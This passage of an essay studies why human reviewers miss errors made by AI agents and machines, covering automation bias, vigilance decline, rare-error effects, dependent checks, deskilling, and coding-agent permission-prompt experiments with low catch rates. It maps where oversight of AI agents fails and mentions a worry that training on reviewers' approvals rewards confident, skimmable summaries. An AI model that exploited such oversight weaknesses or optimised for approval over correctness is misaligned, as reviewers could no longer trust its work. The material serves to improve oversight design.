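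Woods and colleagues explain this through fixation. In an emergency the evidence arrives gradually, so operators form an early judgement that fits what they know at the time. As the situation changes, they may miss or explain away evidence that contradicts this judgement. Some operators keep repeating the same check, some jump between explanations without considering the right one, and others insist that everything is fine. Some problems make fixation more likely because the early signs point strongly to a plausible but wrong answer, and only weaker, later signs point to the right one.

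This is a failure of knowledge-based reasoning. A second person helped to correct it, and it mattered that this person had not already settled on the first answer. Woods and colleagues describe several ways to protect a fresh view, such as adding someone with a different background, having some of the team form their judgement separately, or appointing a person to argue against the majority. A reviewer who starts by reading an agent's persuasive case for paying the $400 storage charge loses some of that fresh view, so it would probably be better to read the contract and the supplier's messages first.

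A second person may not help if everyone relies on the same misleading display. Woods and colleagues describe an operation in which a physician opened a stopcock and unintentionally let a drug that lowers blood pressure flow freely into the patient. The team saw the pressure fall and turned off the infusion device. Its displays showed that it was delivering nothing, so they ruled it out as the cause. A metal shield hid the shrinking bag of fluid. The team chose the right drug to raise the patient's blood pressure, but noticed the flow only when they went to hang a new bag. The patient recovered.

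Opening a stopcock takes no reasoning, and several trained people were in the room. They dealt with the dangerous symptom well but missed its simple cause, because the equipment didn't clearly show it.

Alexander's own study is one of the few to show who caught errors at each of Rasmussen's levels. She reviewed 1,091 reports about commercial passenger flights that crew members sent to a confidential US reporting system between 1988 and 1996. She kept 245 that described a specific error and how someone detected it. For 217 of these, her figures show both the error's level and who noticed it.

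| Who noticed the error | Skill-based (164 errors) | Rule-based (29) | Knowledge-based (24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot who made it | 18.9% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| The other crew member | 18.9% | 31.0% | 20.8% |
| Air traffic control | 58.5% | 58.6% | 25.0% |
| Other ground staff | 3.7% | 0% | 4.2% |

The pilots noticed 12 of their own 24 knowledge-based errors, which surprised Alexander because earlier research suggested that these would be the hardest for them to see. She thinks a familiar rule may make people confident enough to stop checking, whereas people who are improvising know they could be wrong and look for signs of it. This is plausible, but 24 errors is a small sample. It is also little reassurance for a reviewer, who won't know to doubt an improvised answer if the agent presents it as confidently as a routine one.

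We can't calculate catch rates from the table, because it covers only errors that somebody noticed. Pilots have little reason to report a slip they correct straight away, but they have a strong reason to report a violation that a controller has seen, because reporting an unintentional violation can spare them a penalty. This inflates air traffic control's share of the errors caught. Woods and colleagues repeat a similar point from Rasmussen, that incident reports count the errors people failed to correct in time.

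Even with these limits, the results don't support a simple ranking by level. The other crew member's share rises and then falls from left to right, but if people were best at catching other people's knowledge-based errors, it might keep rising. When Alexander sorted the errors into slips, lapses and mistakes, she found no significant difference in who noticed them. Air traffic control caught just over half of the lapses and mistakes and 60.5 per cent of the slips.

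Controllers had an advantage that has little to do with levels, because they knew what the instruction was and could also see what the aircraft was doing. A pilot who mishears an instruction and follows what they heard sees no mismatch, because the aircraft is doing what the pilot intended. Barker's observer could likewise see errors that the nurses missed, partly because the nurses no longer compared their cards with the doctor's order. The equivalent for an agent's work is to give the reviewer the customer's original request instead of the agent's summary.

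What crew members can see in the cockpit may also affect who catches an error. Alexander expected crew members on highly automated aircraft to catch fewer of each other's errors, because it is harder to watch what a colleague enters into a computer. But the other crew member caught the error in 26 of 121 reports from automated aircraft, compared with 7 of 124 from conventional ones. Alexander suggests that extra displays of the target altitude may have helped. She also says crew members on automated aircraft may have noticed errors later, after the errors had become serious enough to report.

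### A separate curve for each level

Nuclear engineers went further and used the taxonomy to calculate probabilities. In 1984, Hannaman and colleagues developed the Human Cognitive Reliability model (HCR), which estimates how likely a control-room crew is to respond to an event in time. An analyst first decides whether the response is skill-based, rule-based or knowledge-based. Each level has its own curve, which shows how the chance of no response falls as the crew gets more time:

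P(t) = exp{−[((t / T½) − γ) / η]^β}

Here *t* is the time available and *T½* is the median time that crews need, so *t / T½* shows how much time they have compared with a typical response. The constants γ, η and β set the shape of the curve and depend on the level. The analyst also adjusts the median for the crew's experience, their stress and the quality of the controls:

T½ = T½ (nominal) × (1 + K₁)(1 + K₂)(1 + K₃)

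In one worked example, a reactor fails to shut down automatically and the crew must shut it down by hand. Crews normally take 25 seconds. The analyst adds 28 per cent for the stress of a potential emergency and makes no adjustment for experience or the controls, which gives a median of 32 seconds. The crew has 79 seconds before pressure becomes dangerous, about 2.47 times the median. With the skill-based constants (γ = 0.7, η = 0.407 and β = 1.2), the crew's chance of failing to respond in time is 0.0029, or about 1 in 340.

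The estimated probability depends heavily on how the response is classified, and choosing the wrong level can change it by up to a factor of a hundred. The example treats the response as skill-based because the crew has practised it, but the crew also recognises a known event and follows a set procedure, which sounds at least as much like Rasmussen's rule-based behaviour. The model's guidance for choosing a level doesn't cover every case.

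The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, tested the model in its operator reliability experiments. *Interim results and conclusions of the EPRI operator reliability experiments program* (Worledge, Joksimovich and Spurgin, 1988) concluded that the basic hypotheses were "partially valid" and needed more work. This gives the model some support, but not enough to treat the three curves as established facts about how people think. Analysts kept using a version called HCR/ORE, sometimes with a decision tree of possible causes.

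Even an accurate version of HCR would be of little use for predicting reviewers' mistakes, because it estimates whether people respond in time and does not account for misdiagnosis. A crew that quickly did the wrong thing would not count as a failure. With a permission prompt, a user who presses "approve" within two seconds is often a greater worry than one who responds too late. HCR might still help predict how often requests go unanswered before a deadline.

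### When the checker follows the first worker

Another method from the nuclear industry addresses a situation closer to a reviewer's. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator, includes a way to estimate how likely a second person is to fail once the first has failed. The estimate depends on how closely the second person's work is tied to the first's, which the handbook calls dependence.

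THERP has five levels of dependence between a checker and the first worker. Each level has its own formula for the probability that the checker misses an error the first worker has made, based on *N*, the probability that the checker would miss an error when working alone. The last two columns apply the formulas to an average checker, who would miss 5 per cent of errors alone, and an excellent one, who would miss 1 per cent.

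| Dependence | Chance of missing the error | If N = 5% | If N = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 5% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 52.5% | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The catch rate is one minus this probability. At high dependence, the average checker catches 47.5 per cent of errors and the excellent one 49.5 per cent, so training the checker barely helps. The three middle formulas can all be written as *d* + (1 − *d*)*N*, where *d* is 1/20, 1/7 or 1/2. It is as if the checker repeats the first worker's error with probability *d* and otherwise works independently. However skilled the checker is, the chance of missing an error can't fall below *d*.

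Engineers used such numbers in an analysis of emergency ventilation equipment. After an earthquake, a maintenance worker has to connect the equipment to a tank, and the analysts put the chance of connecting it wrongly at 0.003. They gave a second maintenance worker and a tank operator who verifies the connection each a 0.5 chance of missing the error, and someone reading a flow gauge a 0.15 chance. These are close to the values for high and moderate dependence respectively. On these assumptions, the two colleagues together would miss 25 per cent of the errors, while the person reading the gauge would miss 15 per cent on their own.

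The numbers in this calculation have a weak basis. Swain and Guttmann documented no technical grounds for the degrees of dependence they assigned. They recommended in their handbook that the values be revised as data became available, but analysts have kept using the formulas unchanged. Analysts also have to judge which level of dependence applies in each case. The fractions 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 are therefore best read as expert opinion about how much a checker's independence matters, and they are not a sound basis for forecasting the catch rate of someone reviewing an AI agent.

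The formulas also leave out the possibility that one failure makes the next less likely. An operator who forgets to start one pump may take more care with the second. A reviewer who has just caught an agent inventing an invoice number might read the next invoice more closely, at least for a while.

Newer methods are meant to explain why one failure leads to another. In 2021 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a model based on cognitive science for analysing how a first failure changes the situation in which people act next. This is useful for thinking about pipelines because an agent's error can change what the reviewer sees. If an agent misreads an order number, the reviewer may see the wrong order beside the invoice, with a price that happens to match. The reviewer can then compare the two correctly and still approve the error.

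Dependence does not correspond neatly to Rasmussen's levels. Checking an invoice against an approval limit is rule-based, but dependence is high if the agent and the reviewer consult the same outdated procedure. Dependence could be low in the storage dispute, which is knowledge-based, if the reviewer phones the warehouse before reading the agent's decision. A designer who sorted these steps by level would expect the reviewer to be most useful in the dispute. That might be right, but the phone call would be a large part of the reason.

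### How consistently people assign the levels

A taxonomy can guide where to place checkpoints only if different people put the same step at the same level. In Alexander's study, two researchers analysed every report separately and discussed any differences until they agreed, so the final figures can't show how often they initially disagreed.

The error counts are also inconsistent with Reason's scheme, in which the number of mistakes should equal the number of rule-based and knowledge-based errors combined. The researchers classified 94 errors as mistakes but only 59 as rule-based or knowledge-based, so at least 35 must have been classified as both mistakes and skill-based, which the scheme does not allow. They made the two classifications independently, and some of the overlap may come from misheard instructions, where a pilot forms the wrong intention while doing something routine.

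Alexander found the skill-based category too broad because it doesn't separate slips from lapses. She recommended first sorting errors into slips, lapses and mistakes, then using Rasmussen's levels only to divide the mistakes.

Finding a category for an error is easier than agreeing on the right one. In a 1997 study that Alexander describes, Wiegmann and Shappell used Reason's scheme to classify 91.3 per cent of the errors in US Navy and Marine Corps aviation accident records. They classified the same share with a second scheme and 86.9 per cent with a third. These high rates don't show which scheme describes the errors best, or whether another team would have assigned the same categories.

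Errors at the higher levels may be the hardest to record accurately. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety, cites researchers who judged reports of skill-based errors to be more reliable than reports of rule-based and knowledge-based ones. In the passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason observes that people may still argue about whether something was a mistake after they have noticed it. A wrong digit in a bank account number is clearly an error, but two experienced managers could disagree about whether paying half of the storage charge was one, and therefore about whether the reviewer who approved it had missed anything.

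Alexander and her colleague at least knew what had gone wrong in each flight before they chose a level. A pipeline designer has to label the steps before the agent runs, without knowing which errors it will make or who will review them.

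## Why do reviewers miss errors made by machines?

Rasmussen's levels describe how an error arose, but a reviewer can miss it for different reasons. The machine may usually be right, the reviewer may have to keep watch for a long time, errors may be rare, or a proper check may take half an hour. Psychologists have mostly studied these causes one at a time, in cockpits, hospitals and laboratories. Some should make reviewers miss more errors on routine steps, and others on steps that need judgement.

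### Automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced each event and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

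The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3 per cent), while students with the aid missed 2.44 (41 per cent), although both groups had the same gauges. Skitka calls these omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine has not flagged it. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent) even though gauges they knew to be accurate contradicted them.

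Overall, the aid still helped. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would see this improvement but would not see that people had become more than ten times as likely to miss the events the aid missed.

These checks took no reasoning. The students only had to compare an instruction with a gauge on the same screen, and those without the aid did very well. Those with the aid were just as able to read the gauge but often didn't act on it, so catch rates don't depend only on how hard a check is. Omission errors should therefore be most common on routine steps where the machine is nearly always right and the reviewer waits for a warning. A clerk who looks only at the invoices an agent has marked as doubtful is in much the same position as the students with the aid.

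Skitka then tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told they could check the aid's instructions, some were told they must, and some also heard an explanation of automation bias. The explanation reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no measurable difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding a second crew member. The second person also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which may be fairly realistic for a busy office. The explanation may have helped with only commission errors because a wrong instruction gives a wary person something to check.

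Experience did not stop airline pilots from acting on a false alarm in a related study. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all shut the engine down, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

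Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Skitka's second experiment suggests that an explanation can at least reduce it.

Their own explanation for the bias is attention. People with several things to do shift their attention away from whatever seems to be running well on its own, and each uneventful hour strengthens the habit. They may also look at evidence that contradicts the machine without taking it in. If so, a log showing that a reviewer opened the scanned invoice does not prove that the reviewer compared the digits. Alberdi (2009) warns that the word "over-reliance" encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures that address only some of the causes.

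Expertise seems to reduce the effect in some kinds of work. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of cases correctly when the AI was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly, so they still got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI was wrong.

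### Wrong advice from a language model

The aids in the older experiments gave short alerts or ratings, whereas a language model can also supply an argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included evaluating a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

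NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model. Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the second group. If these averages cover all six cases, the gap was probably larger on the three with planted errors.

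However, the Pakistani trial had no comparison group without access to the model, so some of the gap could come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline, and wrong AI recommendations pushed their accuracy significantly below it. So bad advice can do harm of its own, though we can't tell how much from the Pakistani trial.

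In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology each answer 16 questions alone, then gave them the chance to change their answers after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these cases (64.6 per cent), which Chanda and colleagues describe as selective trust rather than blanket deference.

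Physicians were much more likely to keep their own answer when they thought no citation supported the model's wrong one. They did so in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 when at least one citation seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so those already half persuaded may have been readier to see support. Still, designers would naturally add citations to help reviewers, and here citations were associated with better decisions when the model was right and worse ones when it was wrong.

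These physicians had also committed to an answer before they saw the model's, whereas reviewers of agents usually see the agent's answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were noticeably more likely to defer to it. Reviewers of agents might therefore resist wrong answers less often than Chanda's physicians did.

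The machine itself may not be the main reason reviewers miss its errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the experimenters labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. A reviewer might be misled just as easily by a colleague's confident draft, so replacing the agent with a person would not remove that risk.

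Commission errors of this kind probably do the most damage on judgement steps. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports that automation bias is especially strong in ambiguous or uncommon cases and under time pressure. It also describes a study of eye doctors whose confidence rose when they used conversational AI, even in cases where they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In the dispute over the storage charge, a reviewer has no gauge to check, and the agent's letter explaining why the company should pay may be the most complete written account of the dispute.

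### Long watches and rare errors

Even a reviewer who does not defer to the machine will struggle to pay attention for hours. Norman Mackworth measured this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), which grew out of concern about wartime radar operators. His volunteers watched a pointer move one step per second around a blank dial for two hours. They had to report when it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 16 per cent of these jumps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28 per cent in each of the other three.

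Most of the decline therefore came early, which fits Cummings's estimate of 20 to 30 minutes. The decline varies by task. Parasuraman found in *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention* (1979) that people became worse at telling signals apart when events came quickly and they had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A reviewer who has to remember the approval limit while invoices scroll past has a task of that kind. Printing the limit beside each amount would remove the need to remember it.

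Vigilance decline should mainly affect routine steps, especially the live monitoring of an agent that rarely needs help. Someone settling a dispute has documents to read and phone calls to make, so the work holds their attention. A reviewer with a queue of invoices is somewhere in between, because they can slow down or take a break, unlike Mackworth's volunteers, but many of the items look the same.

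Rare errors are a separate problem, because people can miss them even when they are not tired. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this *prevalence effect* in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) by asking people to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find a target learn to give up sooner, often before they have searched long enough to find one.

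For someone reviewing an agent's work, the equivalent of prevalence is the agent's error rate. The table applies Wolfe's miss rates to 1,000 invoices. Those rates come from picture searches and would not carry over exactly, but the table shows how a reviewer could miss a larger share of errors as the agent improves.

| Invoices with an error | Errors in 1,000 invoices | Miss rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
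|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 84 | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |

As the agent improves, the reviewer's catch rate falls from 93 to 70 per cent, yet fewer errors get through. A low catch rate therefore doesn't always mean that a checkpoint is badly placed. But the reviewer in the last row of the table reads 1,000 invoices to catch seven errors, and might prevent more harm by spending that time elsewhere.

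Reviewers may miss some errors because they respond too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous response, and the prevalence effect largely disappeared. But in a 2009 study using simulated luggage X-rays, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that people still often missed some types of rare target even when they could correct their answers. Letting reviewers withdraw an approval would probably help when they clicked too fast, but not when they never saw the error.

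Careful review can still work when the targets are rare. Breast screening looks for a disease that about six women in a thousand have, and a Swedish trial randomised 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per thousand women with AI support, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. An aid that picks out likely targets can evidently help people find rare ones. But the AI in that trial helped radiologists inspect X-rays, whereas a person reviewing an agent is looking for the agent's own errors, which the agent may be unable to point out.

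The prevalence effect should be worst on the steps where the agent makes the fewest mistakes. Many of these steps will be routine, but a designer cannot assume that they all are, because current models have uneven abilities. Reading clean invoices and reading handwritten ones are at the same level in Rasmussen's scheme, but if an agent reads the clean ones almost perfectly and misreads a quarter of the handwritten ones, reviewers will find it easier to stay alert on the handwritten pile.

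### The cost of a proper check

People also consider how much work a check will take. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera examined this in *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2017), a review of 40 studies, six of them from health care. They found that automation bias occurs even when people are doing a single task, although many researchers had believed it occurs only when people are doing several things at once. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and checking the machine's answer was complicated.

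This would make judgement steps the more dangerous ones. A reviewer can check an invoice number in seconds, but checking the decision on the storage charge means reading the contract, finding the supplier's messages and phoning the warehouse. Each of those tasks makes it more tempting to accept the agent's answer. Some steps that are routine for a clerk, such as releasing the payment or choosing the ledger code, also take a lot of effort to check, so the effort does not simply rise with Rasmussen's levels.

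The review's evidence is rather indirect, because it compares studies that used different tasks, and few of those studies tested the bias against a control group. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* varied complexity within the same task. Participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong, but neither task complexity nor interruptions changed how often they did so. A complex prescribing task may still be easy to check if participants only need to look up one drug in a reference book. The experiment is therefore evidence against a simple link between the bias and task complexity, but the bias may still depend on how much effort checking takes.

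Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues came closer to testing how the effort of checking affects reliance on AI in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They relied on wrong answers more when the mazes were harder. On those mazes, an explanation reduced this reliance if it made the AI's answer easier to check, and people also relied on wrong answers less when more money was at stake. Participants behaved as if they were deciding whether a check was worth the effort, though solving a maze differs greatly from judging a contract.

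If that is right, a reviewer who approves a difficult decision without investigating may be responding sensibly to a workload of forty decisions an hour. More training in evaluating contracts would then change little, because the reviewer already knows how to do it but doesn't have the time.

### Two nurses, one dose

Hospitals have used human checks on routine steps for decades. Before a nurse gives a child certain medicines, a second nurse must check the drug, the dose and the patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works these out without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse gives the answer away, for example by saying "this is 5 millilitres, isn't it?" *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a check recorded as complete can be either kind.

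In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses, and the nurses completed some form of double-check for more than nine in ten of them. But 3,296 of the checks were primed and only 36 were independent. Primed checks did not reduce errors or their severity compared with a single nurse working alone. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every thousand doses.

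The study is strong evidence that this checkpoint did little as nurses carried it out, but much weaker evidence that independent checks work, because 36 of them are too few for a useful comparison. In their systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) found insufficient evidence that double-checking is better than single-checking, and criticized most studies for not establishing whether the checks were independent.

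Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports that errors were less likely and less serious when nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it. Perhaps nurses who ask for a second opinion have a particular doubt they want resolved. But the researchers did not assign these checks at random, so the nurses who asked may simply have been more careful in general.

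Reviewers can check the right detail and still miss the error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that the double-check by two nurses could still have stopped, but it stopped none of them. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong without recognising the error.

Calculating and measuring a dose is rule-based work for a trained nurse, and the second nurse was usually competent to do it alone. The check was weak because of how the second nurse received the information, a problem that THERP's formulas for dependence are meant to model. An approval screen that shows the agent's answer first produces a primed check, whatever kind of thinking the step requires. This may matter more than people expect on a routine step, because the task is so familiar that agreeing with the answer feels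 like checking it.

### Losing the ability to check

The effects described so far can appear within a single shift. Over time, automation may also take away the practice that made someone a good reviewer. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use and knowledge that people recall easily only if they use it often. An operator who has only been watching a plant must also work out its current condition in the middle of an emergency, which someone running it by hand would already know. Abnormal situations require more skill than normal running, but automation has removed the everyday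 practice through which people acquired that skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Her argument challenges the idea of leaving routine steps to machines and judgement steps to people. The accountant who decides whether to pay for storage knows what a normal delivery looks like from years of matching invoices to orders. If an agent does all the matching, the next accountant may face the same dispute without that background and judge it less well as a result.

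Stephen Casner and colleagues tested which abilities pilots lose in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand flying and instrument scanning had held up reasonably well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. This supports Bainbridge on the loss of thinking skills, the point that matters most for reviewers. However, the study tested only sixteen pilots at one point in time, so it can't show how fast anyone's skills declined.

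Sánchez reports a more recent study of doctors performing colonoscopies before and after AI became a routine part of their work. In procedures without the AI, the share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The doctors' practised perceptual skill seemed to fade, whereas the pilots had kept theirs. The two findings therefore conflict on which of Rasmussen's levels suffers first. The colonoscopy study lacked a control group, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

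Doctors detect more adenomas with the AI switched on, at least for now. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also reviews, AI assistance raised adenoma detection from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Losing unaided skill would matter mostly when the system is off or wrong, and a reviewer's job is to notice when it is wrong.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It is a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. It claims that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who supervises an agent has to follow its plan, judge each decision as an expert would, and anticipate what might go wrong. The agent produces more material than anyone can read, so people take shortcuts, such as trusting that the plan accurately describes what the agent will do or assuming that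 code is correct because it passes its tests. They also get less practice at gathering evidence and considering alternatives. As a result, they become less able to oversee the agent, so they rely on it even more.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread to the agents. Developers often train models on people's approval. A tired reviewer approves fluent, confident summaries that are easy to skim, and if developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour such summaries. This could happen without any developer intending it, wherever approval is used in place of a careful judgement that the work was right.

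They consider the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, while an agent prompts them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also cite users who report struggling to pay attention, and a study that recorded reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

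A better reply to the paper is that much of its evidence concerns people who hand their own work to AI, such as the essay writers, rather than people who review AI's work. Mitchell and colleagues focus on users who are also overseers, but a company could appoint reviewers who keep practising by doing part of the job by hand. Reviewers who report being bored may still be as skilled as ever. Sánchez's review, which covers only medicine, finds that the evidence of harm comes from isolated or weakly designed studies and is too limited to show how large the effects are or whether they last. That seems the right conclusion about the long-term claim for now.

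The paper's short-term claim is much better supported because it does not depend on anyone losing a skill. Skitka's students could read a gauge, and the nurses knew how to calculate a dose. The two claims also require different measurements. A company can plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers are paying attention today. To learn whether they are losing their skills, it would have to give them whole cases to settle without the agent and repeat this over several years.

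## How well do people catch agent errors on routine steps?

The best evidence about routine steps comes from permission prompts in coding agents. The agent asks the user to approve commands that list files, run tests or install packages. These steps are routine for a competent programmer, who only has to apply a known rule to recognise a command that wipes a disk. Such prompts are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examines 15 production systems that pause for approval, and most of them ask about one command or call at a time.

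### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a large experiment it ran on these prompts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

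The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, an automated check that blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
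|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers did worse on the commands the automated check missed, which are the ones a designer might keep a person in place to catch. They refused 14.6 per cent of the commands the check blocked (137 of 937), but only 5.2 per cent of those it missed (6 of 116). If the testers' refusals had been independent of the check's results, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, and a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such studies. Adding the testers' refusals to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

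THERP's formula for dependence gives an estimate of how strong the overlap is. On average, testers missed 86.4 per cent of the commands, but they missed 94.8 per cent of those the check had missed. This makes *d* about 0.62, slightly above the 0.5 that THERP uses for high dependence. With only six refusals, *d* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The testers were answering ordinary prompts, so the check's verdict can't have swayed them. The overlap more likely arose because some commands were harder than others for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

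Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habit and declining vigilance could both explain the drop. But people who quickly approve everything also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so unless the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, the drop may partly reflect which testers got that far.

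The 13.6 per cent catch rate may not apply to developers at work. The testers had no code or customers of their own to protect, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if users accept fewer interruptions. On the other hand, the planted commands were plain, and knowing about the evaluation should have made people more careful, if it had any effect. Even if developers guarding their own database caught three times as many of the commands as these testers did, they would still miss more than half.

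The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. But the check's 89 per cent can't be the result of blocking indiscriminately, because Anthropic had earlier reported false alarms on only 0.4 per cent of actions in real traffic.

### Approvals and rejections in ordinary use

According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Neither figure measures how often people catch errors, because neither shows which commands or plans were bad. The figures therefore do not establish that people catch errors in plans and miss them in commands.

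Most commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. A user who refuses 3 per cent turns down 300, which could include all ten dangerous prompts or none. Automated reviewers have high approval rates too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews some of the actions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI reports that the reviewing agent approves around 99 per cent of the actions it reviews, and boredom presumably doesn't explain that rate.

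A rejected plan may contain no error. The user might prefer a different approach, want something simpler, or have thought of a better request after reading the plan. The 39 per cent figure suggests that people engage with plans more than with single commands, but it leaves out the bad plans they accepted, which a catch rate has to count. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the catch rate by planting known errors among the approval requests.

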